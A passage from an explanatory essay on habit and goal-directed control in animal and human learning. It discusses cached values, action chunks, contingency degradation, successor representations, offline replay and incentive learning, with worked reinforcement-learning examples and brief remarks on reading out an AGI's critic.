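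Zhang and colleagues tested their equation by putting motion sensors on the toothbrushes of 40 people in one study and 79 in another, and following them for about three weeks. Habit strength computed from past brushing predicted later brushing better than people's own ratings of their habits. In the larger study, it also predicted better than a measure of how often they had brushed. Repetition is therefore useful for prediction, but brushing never lost its value during the studies, so the results can't be used to distinguish a value-free habit from a cached value.

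A habit system that only repeats past actions cannot find rewarding ones. Miller and colleagues solve this by letting it learn from everything the animal does, including actions that the goal-directed system chose. In one simulation, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was. After 1,000 trials, the two swapped. The goal-directed system soon favored B, but the habit system went on favoring A until the agent had chosen B consistently for a long time. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* describes a similar arrangement, in which the habit system learns to mimic the goal-directed one. The habit system's error signal measures how far the chosen action departs from the habitual action, whereas a critic's would measure how far the reward departs from the expected reward.

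Experiments on mice have found a signal of roughly this type. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or high. They recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, where it rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site. The response shrank as the mouse learned the task and grew again when an unfamiliar sound replaced the usual one. It did not depend on whether the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

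The experimenters then triggered dopamine release in this area as the mice made certain choices. Over a session, the mice became biased toward those choices. Triggering release at the same moment in the ventral striatum, where dopamine did follow reward, had no such effect. This is good evidence that a brain can strengthen an action without registering whether it led to a reward. It is less direct evidence about lever-pressing habits, because the mice never took a devaluation test and the tail of the striatum is not the dorsolateral region that Yin and colleagues damaged in rats.

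Human data raise a further doubt about cached values. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalyzed seven datasets with a total of 594 people. In most of them, people learned by trial and error which of three responses went with each of two to six items. A learner with cached values should become less likely to repeat a mistake each time they make it. People did this when they had few items to learn, but with six items, they showed no sign of avoiding their past mistakes in four of the five datasets that included six-item sets.

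The best-fitting model combined working memory, which is fast but has limited capacity, with a slow process that strengthened a response equally after "correct" and "incorrect" feedback. The slow process alone would perform at chance. But because working memory steers people toward right answers, the slow process mostly repeats right answers, and its behavior resembles that of a system that has learned their value. Researchers could therefore fit a model with cached values to this behavior quite well even if people stored no such values. Collins's participants learned new material in every block, though, so the result concerns the early growth of habit-like responding, not responding after overtraining.

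### Habits as chunks of action

Dezfouli and Balleine have a different proposal, which *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* illustrates with a regular tea drinker. This person may combine three steps into the single action of making tea: putting a teabag in the pot, adding hot water and pouring the tea. They still decide whether to make tea, but after that each movement triggers the next without the person reconsidering its outcome.

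Dezfouli and Balleine give a rule for when an agent should join two actions in this way. It should do so if

expected loss from not looking < average reward per second × seconds saved

Suppose that a lever press is followed by a light or a tone, equally often, and that both mean food in the tray. The rat loses nothing by going to the tray without checking which came on, so the two actions can merge into a chunk. Suppose instead that after the tone a different action would earn two drops of juice, while going to the tray earns one. A rat that doesn't check misses one drop half the time, or 0.5 drops on average. In the simulations, a planned choice takes 0.4 seconds and the next step of a chunk takes 0.1, so not checking saves 0.3 seconds. A rat earning one drop every five seconds gains only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 drops in that time, so it should keep checking.

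The brain could estimate the expected loss from the same prediction errors that train a critic. On this theory, the animal would use those errors to learn which actions it can safely run together, not how much a habit is worth.

A simulated rat still evaluated each action separately after 3,000 choices. By 9,000, it had joined visiting the tray and pressing the lever into one chunk, so each visit triggered another press. Devaluing the food then had no immediate effect on pressing. The lack of reward gradually lowered the average reward until saving time had no value. Only then did the chunk break up and pressing decline. The same mechanism makes the simulated rat slow to stop when pressing delays the food, a result that was hard to explain with cached values.

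The explanation depends on where the chunk begins and ends. Dezfouli and Balleine cite an experiment in which rats performed two actions in one order for one food and in the reverse order for another. When the experimenters devalued one food, the rats cut back on the sequence that led to it, so rats take account of the outcome at the end of a chunk. The simulated habit is insensitive to devaluation because the food comes in the middle of the chunk, between visiting the tray and pressing again. If the chunk instead ran from the press to the tray, it would end at the food, and by the same reasoning devaluation should stop it at once.

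Several predictions separate chunks from cached values. If an experimenter starts the test partway through a practiced sequence, a chunked habit should not appear, because nothing has triggered it. A cached value for pressing would be the same however the rat reached the lever. If food starts to arrive free, with no penalty for pressing, the average reward doesn't fall, so the chunk should persist indefinitely. Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that nobody had tested this, partly because free food suppresses pressing for other reasons. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, add that in tasks with two successive choices, a habitual first choice should lead to a habitual second one.

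Reaction times already offer some support. People who press buttons in response to cues get much faster with practice if the cues come in a fixed order, but not if the order is random. Chunks can form only when the next step is predictable. An earlier model by Keramati and colleagues, which relied on cached values, implies that people should speed up in both cases.

### What a readout of the critic would show

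All three theories predict that an overtrained rat will press for devalued food in extinction, but they make different predictions about what an observer would find by measuring the critic while the rat presses.

| Theory | What drives the overtrained press | What the critic would show | What happens if the press keeps earning the unwanted food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values (Daw and colleagues) | A stored value for pressing | A high value that matches the behavior | The stored value falls, and pressing with it |
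| Repetition (Miller and colleagues) | The strength of the link between the box and the press | A value, high or low, that plays no part in the habit | The habit persists unless goal-directed control overrides it |
| Chunks (Dezfouli and Balleine) | The previous action in the sequence | A value for the whole sequence, but none worked out for the press inside it | The average reward falls until the chunk breaks up |

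An observer can predict a habit from the critic only if the cached-value theory is right. If habits carry no value, the critic's estimate of the lever's worth could be perfectly accurate and the observer still couldn't tell from it that the rat will press. A high value would be no better as a guide, since it could be left over from before the pressing became habitual.

Greenstreet and colleagues explain their results in mice with a model that has a critic, an actor that learns from reward, and a value-free controller that learns from repetition. The actor masters the task first, and the value-free controller copies it. As rewards become predictable, the actor's associations fade and the value-free controller takes over, but the critic keeps its estimates. Reading the critic in an expert mouse would then reveal how much reward each sound predicts, but not what was choosing the mouse's movements.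 This conclusion depends on their assumption that the actor's associations decay once prediction errors are small, which they support by citing work on the striatum.

Daw and colleagues also expected each controller's activity to reflect its own preferences even while the other was acting. They suggested identifying which one is in charge by seeing which controller's activity better matches behavior, then checking that the match switches when longer training should have transferred control. An observer of a brain-like AGI could do something similar, but would need to compare readings with behavior across situations in which the controllers disagree, rather than rely on a single reading.

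Miller and colleagues point out that brain signals for model-free and model-based value overlap heavily, mostly in regions that support goal-directed or Pavlovian behavior rather than habits. They conclude that both kinds of value belong to the goal-directed system. Byrnes also objects to calling habits model-free. If they are right, an observer can learn more from a critic about what an agent is trying to get than about what it will do from habit. To predict the habits, the observer would have to measure how strongly each situation triggers each action, and a value signal doesn't contain that information.

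## When an action stops producing its outcome

Contingency degradation changes how much an outcome depends on an action. Psychologists measure that dependence with ΔP ("delta P"), the difference an action makes to the probability of an outcome:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If food follows 60 percent of presses and never comes without a press, ΔP is 0.6. If food is just as likely when the rat doesn't press, ΔP is 0, even though food still follows 60 percent of presses. When ΔP is negative, the rat would get more food by not pressing the lever.

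### Free food and the press that adds nothing

ΔP is hard to vary because a rat's own rate of pressing can alter how often reward comes with and without a press. Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, solved this by setting two reward probabilities for every second of the session, one for when the rat pressed and one for when it didn't. Fifty-seven rats learned to press for water under a high positive contingency. Hammond then moved them to a weaker, zero or negative one, and their pressing declined.

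The decline under zero contingency is the most informative result. A press was still as likely to bring water as in training, so the rats can't have slowed down because pressing had stopped working. The only change was that water now also came when they didn't press.

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a later schedule of this kind. In training, each second with a press had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. The experimenters then degraded the contingency by giving each second without a press the same chance. A rat that pressed in 15 seconds of every minute would earn 0.75 pellets a minute on average in training. After the change, it would get 3 a minute whether or not it pressed.

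The free food makes the result harder to interpret. *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning* describes the objection to Hammond's experiment that free rewards may strengthen competing behavior, such as going to the place where the reward arrives, which alone would reduce pressing. Later experimenters answered the objection by training two actions with two different outcomes and degrading only one of the pairs. In the cocaine experiment, one lever earned grain pellets and another earned chocolate pellets, in separate sessions. If chocolate was the free food, it arrived in both sessions, so it should have drawn the rat away from both levers about equally. Only the chocolate lever had become pointless, so a rat that slows down more on that lever has noticed the change. Even with this design, a rat that eats a lot of free chocolate may come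 to want chocolate less, which would be a mild devaluation.

### What an animal can learn during the procedure

Experimenters test devaluation in extinction, but they can't test contingency degradation that way, because a rat has to spend time under the new rule to learn that food now comes whether or not it presses. A rat that keeps pressing may have a habit, or it may just be learning slowly.

Such learning can take days. In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for food pellets. They then stopped rewarding presses and delivered pellets at random, every 80 seconds on average. The mice pressed significantly less on day 8 of the new schedule than on day 1. After training, the level of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, dipped and rebounded in the dorsomedial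 striatum following a press. This pattern was still present on day 1 of the new schedule but had disappeared by day 8. Anyone who tested the mice only on day 1 could have mistaken slow learning for habit. The schedule was a less conclusive test than Hammond's, however, because presses had stopped producing food altogether, so ordinary extinction could explain the drop in pressing.

Other experimenters make ΔP negative with an omission schedule, in which each press postpones a reward that would otherwise arrive by itself. Dezfouli and Balleine's overtrained rats kept pressing on such a schedule. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a similar experiment with a 20-second delay. In a one-hour session, mice with limited training cut their pressing significantly, while overtrained mice kept pressing at a high rate and so received fewer rewards. The two groups licked about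 equally often, so a difference in their interest in the drink probably doesn't explain the result.

A mouse that presses at least once every 20 seconds gets no rewards on this schedule, even over an hour of feedback. It can learn that pressing no longer works, but not that waiting would earn a reward, because it never waits long enough to get one.

Contingency degradation and devaluation tests often lead to the same conclusion. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a group of rats did not change how fast they pressed when the experimenters degraded the contingency, and they did not press less when the experimenters later devalued the food.

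In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures, or with certain pathways disrupted, no longer responded to contingency degradation but remained sensitive to devaluation. The hippocampus is a brain region important for memory and for telling places apart.

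In *A hippocampo-cortical pathway detects changes in the validity of an action*, Piquet, Faugère and Parkes (2024) found that animals became less sensitive to contingency degradation when the ventral hippocampus was temporarily inhibited, but not when the dorsal hippocampus was. In further tests, they traced the problem to learning about the surroundings, in particular whether being in the box predicts reward. An animal needs something like this to estimate P(outcome | no action). Without it, an animal could still know that pressing brings food, and could stop when the food turns bad, but it would have trouble detecting that the food would have come without pressing.

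### Removing a contingency and reversing it

Researchers use the term "contingency degradation" both for making an action irrelevant to the outcome and for making it counterproductive, but a learned critic would respond differently to the two.

Suppose a critic stores one value for pressing during a given second and another for withholding, and neither value includes what happens in later seconds. In training, 60 percent of presses earn a reward worth 1 and withholding earns nothing, so the values settle at 0.6 for pressing and 0 for withholding. If the experimenter now makes reward 60 percent likely without a press as well, ΔP falls to 0. The value of withholding rises toward 0.6 but on average never exceeds it. The two values end up about equal, so something else, such as the effort of pressing, has to determine the choice.

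If reward without a press becomes 90 percent likely, ΔP falls to −0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average value of withholding after n samples is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This is 0.59 after 10 samples and 0.62 after 11, so withholding overtakes pressing on the eleventh.

The value of pressing stays at 0.6 and is correct throughout. The value of withholding is stale, and the critic can correct it only when the agent withholds, which it rarely does. An agent that withholds in one second out of ten would need about 110 seconds to collect 11 samples. An agent that presses every second would never collect any, so its value for withholding could stay badly wrong forever.

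Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, compared the two procedures directly. They trained rats on a 60-second interval schedule and then paired them. One rat in each pair moved to a 20-second omission schedule. Its partner received pellets at the same moments, regardless of what the partner did. Both rats therefore got the same amount of food, but ΔP was negative for the rat on the omission schedule and zero for its partner.

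Intact rats gradually pressed less within a single session, both on the omission schedule and when the food was free. Rats with damage to both the prelimbic and infralimbic areas of the medial prefrontal cortex pressed less on the omission schedule but kept pressing at a high rate when the food was free. The damaged rats that had received free food also pressed unusually often the next day, in a test without food.

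A rat that relied on a critic like the one in the example might behave this way. It would learn to stop when pressing lost it food, but would have little reason to stop when pressing had no effect. Free pellets also sometimes arrived by chance just after a press, which could keep the rat pressing. This couldn't happen on the omission schedule. Coutureau and colleagues themselves describe the problem as an abnormal response to the balance of earned and free rewards. In a second experiment, damaged rats adapted normally as the delay between press and pellet grew to eight seconds, so they had no general difficulty with delays. The first experiment had only six damaged rats under each rule, but it is a good reason not to treat a reversed contingency as a stronger version of a removed one.

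### Overtrained people and a reversed contingency

Molinero and colleagues tested whether practice makes people less sensitive to a reversed contingency, using the probabilities in the example above. A shape on a screen indicated which key to use. Participants could press once a second, and each press had a 60 percent chance of earning coins. During training, seconds without a press earned nothing. In the test, a press still had a 60 percent chance of earning coins, but a second without a press had a 90 percent chance, so ΔP moved from 0.6 to −0.3.

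Molinero and colleagues reversed the contingency because pressing a key takes almost no effort, so pressing as often as possible remains the best strategy while ΔP is above zero, even if it has fallen. At zero, pressing does no harm. They apply this point to an earlier study in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder pressed more than other people after a contingency changed. The difference appeared mainly when the contingency was weak but still positive, so frequent pressing still earned the most.

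Fifty students took part in Experiment 1 on three consecutive days. Each had 24 two-minute training blocks with one shape and 6 with another. If practice produces habits, they should have found it harder to stop pressing for the shape with 24 blocks. The researchers ran two more experiments and preregistered all three, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

| Experiment | People | Seconds with a press, less-trained shape (training → test) | Seconds with a press, overtrained shape (training → test) | Bayes factor for no overtraining effect |
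|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 88% → 36% | 90% → 38% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 57 | 88% → 63% | 92% → 62% | 6.3 |
| 3 | 147 | 91% → 38% | 91% → 40% | 2.6 |

A Bayes factor of 7.1 means that the results were about seven times more likely if overtraining had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. The effect size in Experiment 1, d_z, was −0.01, which means the average difference between the two shapes was about a hundredth of the standard deviation of that difference across people.

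One comparison in Experiment 1 did hint at a habit. In the first reversed block each person met, people facing the overtrained shape seemed slightly more persistent, though the difference was not significant. The researchers made Experiment 3 large enough to detect an effect of that size, but the difference did not reappear.

These results count against the idea that this much extra practice shifts control to a process that ignores consequences. They don't count against cached values in general, because a critic would also show no effect of overtraining. With a learning rate of 0.1, its value for pressing gets within 1 percent of its final level after about 44 samples. Six training blocks already contained more than 600 presses, so 18 further blocks would barely change that value.

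The students also adapted faster than the example suggests. A critic that tried withholding only as often as the students did in training would need most of a two-minute block to change its preference, yet in Experiment 1 the students withheld in more than 60 percent of the test seconds. A higher learning rate or more experimentation could explain this, as could reasoning, since the instructions told the students that coins might arrive without a press.

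Whether students had already experienced a reversal may have mattered more than how much they had practiced. In Experiment 3, students experienced their first reversal on day 1, with a third shape they had practiced for only two blocks, and they pressed in 62 percent of the test seconds. On day 3, with the other two shapes, they pressed in about 39 percent. In Experiment 2, students experienced their first reversal on day 3 and pressed in about 62 percent. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, but it is consistent with people learning that the rules of the game can change.

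Some people kept pressing because they were mistaken about its effect. After each block, participants rated how far their pressing had produced or prevented the coins. Those who persisted in the reversed blocks tended to be those who still believed that pressing helped. Molinero and colleagues count this persistence as goal-directed, since pressing made sense given what these participants believed.

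The students may have formed habits that the test missed. The test required people to hold back a response, and Molinero and colleagues cite evidence that people still choose deliberately whether to respond at all, even after long practice. They also consider that three days may have been too short, although pressing for the overtrained shape had leveled off after three blocks. Other attempts to use devaluation tests to find overtrained habits in people have run into similar trouble.

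### A critic that stores predictions

The critics considered up to now store only totals, which is why news about one outcome can't reach them. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed a way to keep more information without having to plan. An agent with a successor representation stores two things separately: which situations it can expect to visit from each starting point, and how rewarding each situation is. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* gives the value of a situation s as

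V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

R(s′) is the reward in situation s′. M(s, s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the agent expects when starting from s, with later visits discounted. Σ sums over all situations, including s itself. As Carvalho and colleagues explain, an agent can learn M by the same kind of TD update that a critic uses for values, with visits in place of rewards. When it needs a value, it multiplies each M(s, s′) by R(s′) and adds the results, without searching through possible futures.

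Suppose a person learns two sequences of pictures. A boat leads to a tree and then a clock, which pays 10 coins. A shoe leads to a lamp and then a cup, which pays 1 coin. The clock is two steps from the boat, so with a discount of 0.9 per step, M(boat, clock) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the boat is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. By the same calculation, the shoe is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

The person now sees only the later parts of the sequences. In one version, the tree still leads to the clock and the lamp to the cup, but the clock pays 1 coin and the cup pays 10. The agent updates R for the two final pictures. When it next evaluates the boat and the shoe, it gets 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 for the boat and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for the shoe. Its preference has reversed, although it has not seen either picture again.

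In another version, the payments stay the same, but the tree now leads to the cup and the lamp to the clock. The agent learns both changes. But its stored prediction for the boat still ends at the clock, because the agent would have to start from the boat again to update that prediction. It therefore still values the boat at 8.1, when the correct value is 0.81.

| Agent | Boat and shoe after training | After the payments swap | After the sequences swap |
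|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 (stale) | 8.1 and 0.81 (stale) |
| Successor representation | 8.1 and 0.81 | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 (stale) |
| Full planning from a world model | 8.1 and 0.81 | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 |

After the sequences swap, the agent's values also contradict one another. It correctly values the tree at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The boat leads only to the tree, so it can't be worth more than 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the agent still values it higher. An observer who knew the sequence and could read both values could tell that the boat's value is out of date.

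In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) looked for this pattern in people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the design of such an experiment. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see the sequences from the second picture onward, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting pictures, which they have not seen since the change. Either swap makes the other starting picture the better choice, so a full planner should switch equally readily after both, while an agent with only cached values should switch after neither.

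In two behavioral studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences. Neither full planning nor cached values alone predicts this difference. An agent that relied entirely on a successor representation would not adapt to the changed sequences at all. People did adapt to them, though less well, so they may also plan some of the time.

A planner that learns transitions more slowly than rewards can also produce this result. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates one with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In the picture example, such a planner would change its preference after seeing each changed reward once, but would need to see each changed transition twice. More exposure should therefore help it. An agent with a successor representation shouldn't benefit,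 however often it sees the tree lead to the cup, unless it starts from the boat again or goes over the whole sequence in memory.

A successor representation can also fail when only rewards change. M depends on the choices the agent was making when it learned the predictions, as the definition in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* shows. Suppose the person could always have turned from the tree to a bell, but never did because the bell paid nothing, so M(boat, bell) is 0. If the bell starts paying 20 coins, the boat should be worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, but the agent still computes 8.1 because its predictions don't include the route to the bell.

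This problem doesn't arise in the standard devaluation test, since the rat has already gone from lever to pellet hundreds of times. A rat with a successor representation would still predict a pellet after a press, but it would multiply that prediction by the pellet's new value, 0, so the lever would have no value to it even before its first press in the test. *Reward Bases* describes this kind of revaluation as instantaneous. Contingency degradation would be much harder for the same rat, because it would have to relearn the predictions from experience. A healthy rat of this kind could therefore pass the devaluation test but be slow to respond to free food, which would look like the effect of hippocampal damage.

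### Repairing a stale value offline

Even an agent that stores only totals could pass the devaluation test if something corrected those totals beforehand. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, question the idea that model-based and model-free systems compete for control of behavior, and propose that the model-based system helps train the model-free one. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* explains how this works in DYNA, a reinforcement learning design. While the agent is doing something else, it replays past situations and actions, uses its world model to simulate what would follow now, and updates its cached values as if it had experienced the result.

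Suppose the rat whose stored value for pressing is 0.9 has learned in its home cage that pellets are worth 0. Each time it replays a press, its world model predicts a pellet, which now has no value, so the critic lowers the value of pressing by 10%. After 7 replays the value is 0.43, and after 22 it is below 0.09. When the experimenter puts the lever back, the rat looks up this low value and doesn't press, even though it has done no planning at the lever and has never actually pressed for a pellet it didn't want.

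Replay could repair the successor representation too. In the picture example, replaying the steps from boat to tree and from shoe to lamp would gradually link the starting pictures to their new endings. With a learning rate of 0.1, seven replays of each step would be enough to reverse the preference.

There is some evidence that human brains do something like this. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* cites magnetic recordings of brain activity that detected a backward replay signal 160 milliseconds after a reward. The signal was associated with learning the value of a path the person had not taken. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, 24 people played a thief who moves through buildings to steal money. They learned a two-stage route, then found that the payoffs at the second stage had changed, and later returned to the start,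 where the experimenters could see whether their first choice had changed too. *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* summarizes earlier work on similar tasks as linking offline replay to a greater change in behavior, though this link doesn't show that replay caused the change.

Replay is also a poor explanation for quick adjustments. In those tasks, several minutes passed between learning about the change and acting on it, but people can also switch strategies from one trial to the next. *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* points out that DYNA could do this only by storing several sets of responses and retrieving them at will, and any version of DYNA in the brain may be unable to do that.

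Overtrained rats pose a different difficulty. They keep pressing even though they have had at least as much time for replay as the mice and people in the other experiments, since an aversion usually takes several pairings with illness. Perhaps rats don't replay well-practiced actions, or perhaps their pressing doesn't depend on a cached value that replay could correct.

A rat can pass the devaluation test without recalculating the value of pressing when it reaches the lever. It could combine a stored prediction of the outcome with the food's new value, or look up a value for pressing that replay has already lowered. Experimenters can partly distinguish these possibilities by changing what leads to what, which makes stored predictions wrong, and by testing before there has been time for replay. The difference would matter to anyone reading out the rat's critic. If the rat plans at the lever,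 the critic could still hold an outdated high value, as it does in the driver who has just moved house. After replay, the critic's value would be low before the rat reached the lever.

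## Thirsty rats and salt-starved rats: when a value must be relearned and when it changes at once

In the examples so far, we assumed that a rat planning at the lever has an up-to-date value for the outcome, the w(o) of the model-based calculation. Experiments on thirst show that this value may be out of date. In experiments on salt, however, rats are suddenly drawn to a signal for something they have only ever found disgusting.

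### Sugar water for a thirsty rat

In the late 1980s Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned a sucrose solution and the other food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them in extinction. A thirsty rat has more use for sucrose solution than for dry pellets, so a rat that knew what each action earned should have favored the sucrose action. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, report that the rats did so only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Without that experience, the reward an action had earned did not affect the rats' choice.

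Dickinson and Dawson called the missing step incentive learning, which means learning what an outcome is worth in a bodily state by experiencing the outcome in that state. Tolman had argued in 1949 that animals need this direct experience.

Lopez and colleagues tested whether rats also need it when they only become less thirsty. Their first two experiments used 32 rats, which alternated between days of thirst and days with free access to water. Half the rats drank the future reward, a flavored solution of sucrose or of a starchy carbohydrate, on their thirsty days, and the other half drank it on their free-water days. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. After four training sessions, half of each group got free access to water, and the next day the experimenters tested every rat in extinction.

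| State in which the rat had drunk the solution before training | State during the test | Presses in the test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the rats in the first row pressed reliably less than the others. The rats in the second row had also had all the water they wanted, and they knew the solution just as well, but they had only ever drunk it when thirsty. (Their figure of 107 percent looks high, but did not differ reliably from the figures for the two thirsty groups.)

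The solution had lost some of its value for both groups that were no longer thirsty. When pressing earned it again, they pressed at 71 and 77 percent of their training level, compared with 96 and 85 percent for the thirsty groups. The rats in the second row had not learned of this drop in value before the extinction test.

A further experiment showed that incentive learning affects particular actions. Twenty-four rats drank one solution when thirsty and another when not, then learned to press a lever for one and pull a chain for the other. By the end of training they performed both actions about six times a minute. When tested without thirst, they did less of the action that had earned the solution they had drunk in that state. Both solutions had come in the same box, so a change in how the rats felt about the box can't explain the difference.

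The same rule holds in the other direction. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained 28 rats that had free access to water, then tested half of them when they were thirsty. Thirst increased pressing only in rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. They also cite a 1979 experiment in which rats in a hot room learned to avoid a source of heat. The rats kept avoiding it in a cold room, where the warmth should have been welcome, until they had felt the warmth there. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* describes incentive learning in mice that became hungrier after training.

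### A lever that announced salt water

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) gave rats a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater. Rats normally hate this solution and won't drink it, so the experimenters squirted it into their mouths through an implanted tube. Just before each squirt, a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played. A different lever and sound on the opposite side came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. This was Pavlovian training, because the rats' actions didn't affect what they got.

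The 12 rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings of each kind, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers again, but without the squirts.

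The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. That day they pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not made them more eager to approach levers in general. More than 80 percent of the rats also licked their lips or paws toward the end of the salt lever's presentations, as rats do when something tastes good.

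The rats did not taste the strong salt solution in their new state until after this test. They then reacted mostly with pleasure, but receiving salt after the lever appeared did not make the lever any more attractive than it already was. That night they drank about 21 milliliters of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 normally. Five days after the test, when their salt balance had recovered, the lever had become partly repellent again, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the salt appetite.

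Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have taught the rats that a metal lever can be attractive, which could have made the change easier. That can't have been the whole cause, because the third lever didn't become more attractive.

They also looked for Fos, a protein that nerve cells make after strong activity, in 21 other rats. When rats with a salt appetite met the salt lever, Fos in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, was up to 1,700 percent higher than in rats in a normal state. In the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine cells, it was more than 450 percent higher. Salt appetite without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer areas, and Dayan and Berridge note that it produced no significant increase in the ventral tegmental area.

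The groups were small, and the threefold rise in the orbitofrontal cortex was not statistically significant. Fos also can't show what the cells were signaling or when, because that requires electrical or chemical recordings. But it shows that the lever and the appetite together activated the brain's reward circuits before the rats had experienced salt as pleasant.

| | Sugar water and thirst | Salt water and salt appetite |
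|---|---|---|
| What the rats learned | An action earns sugar water | A lever's arrival means salt water is coming |
| What came between that event and the taste | Walking to a tray and opening a flap | Nothing the rat had to do |
| What the experimenters measured | How often the rats performed the action | Approach to the lever, which gained the rats nothing |
| Effect of the new state without a new taste | None detected | Repulsion turned into attraction |

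### Why no learned value predicts the attraction

A TD critic with a learning rate of 0.1 shows how badly a cached value fails in the salt experiment. If a squirt of salt water is worth −1, and we leave out discounting, the lever's value after 50 pairings is

−(1 − 0.9⁵⁰) = −0.99

The injections don't change the lever's learned value, so the critic still predicts repulsion when the lever next appears. Nothing follows the lever during the test, so its value drifts toward 0 and would reach −0.35 after ten presentations. More presentations would bring it closer to 0 but never above it, so this critic could explain rats losing their fear of the lever, but not rats chewing it. If salt water worth +1 followed each presentation, the lever's value would become positive on the seventh taste. Even with a learning rate of 1, the critic would need one taste, and the rats got no salt water during the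 test.

Keeping predictions separate from rewards doesn't help either. A successor representation would correctly predict salt water from the lever, then multiply that prediction by the only reward it had learned for salt water, −1. A full planner that learned w(o) from experience would do the same, and replay would also use the −1. Dayan and Berridge compare planning to searching a tree of possible futures, and point out that the rats' tree contained no outcome in which salt was pleasant.

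The rats' brains therefore needed some way to value salt water that did not depend on how it had tasted before. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, on which Robinson and Berridge draw, adjusts a learned value using a number κ (kappa) that represents the animal's present bodily state. In one version, a reward r counts as

r + log κ

When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the learned value doesn't change. If salt appetite raised κ to 10, the value of a cue worth −1 would rise to −1 + 2.3 = 1.3, making the cue attractive.

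But if κ applied to every cue, the third lever's value would rise from 0 to 2.3, yet the rats ignored that lever. The adjustment has to apply to the salt lever alone, so something in the brain must register that this lever predicts salt, and a cached value doesn't contain that information. Dayan and Berridge say that the equation describes the change in value without explaining how the brain produces it.

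They propose that Pavlovian predictions can be model-based. On their account, the lever makes the rat expect the taste of salt, separately from how bad that taste has been. The rat's current bodily state determines what the taste is worth. This explains why the change was immediate, why it affected only one lever and why it partly reversed when the rats recovered.

The rats may have needed less foresight than the term "model-based" suggests. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the simplest mechanism would be Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, in which a signal activates some of the brain's sensory response to what it predicts. If the lever arouses a faint version of the response to salt, the circuits that make salt attractive to a salt-starved rat could respond to the lever too, without any search through possible futures. In a 1982 experiment they cite, rats could still revalue what they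 had learned about salt without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that supports much of its flexible learning.

When Dayan and Berridge published the account in 2014, they acknowledged that nobody had yet written a full algorithm for it. It also needs an explanation for the thirsty rats, which could predict sugar water perfectly well.

### Salt does not rescue the action that earned it

Salt may be special. A lack of it can kill, so evolution may have given rats an inborn attraction to salt when they need it, with no equivalent for sugar water and thirst. A 1968 experiment by Krieckhaus and Wolf seems to support this. *Ingestive Classics*, from SSIB, a society of researchers on eating and drinking, describes work of this kind. Rats learned how to get salt when they didn't need it. When experimenters then depleted them of sodium for the first time, the rats worked harder for salt,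 although none was present during the test. It looks as if the rats reasoned that the lever brings salt and that they now want salt.

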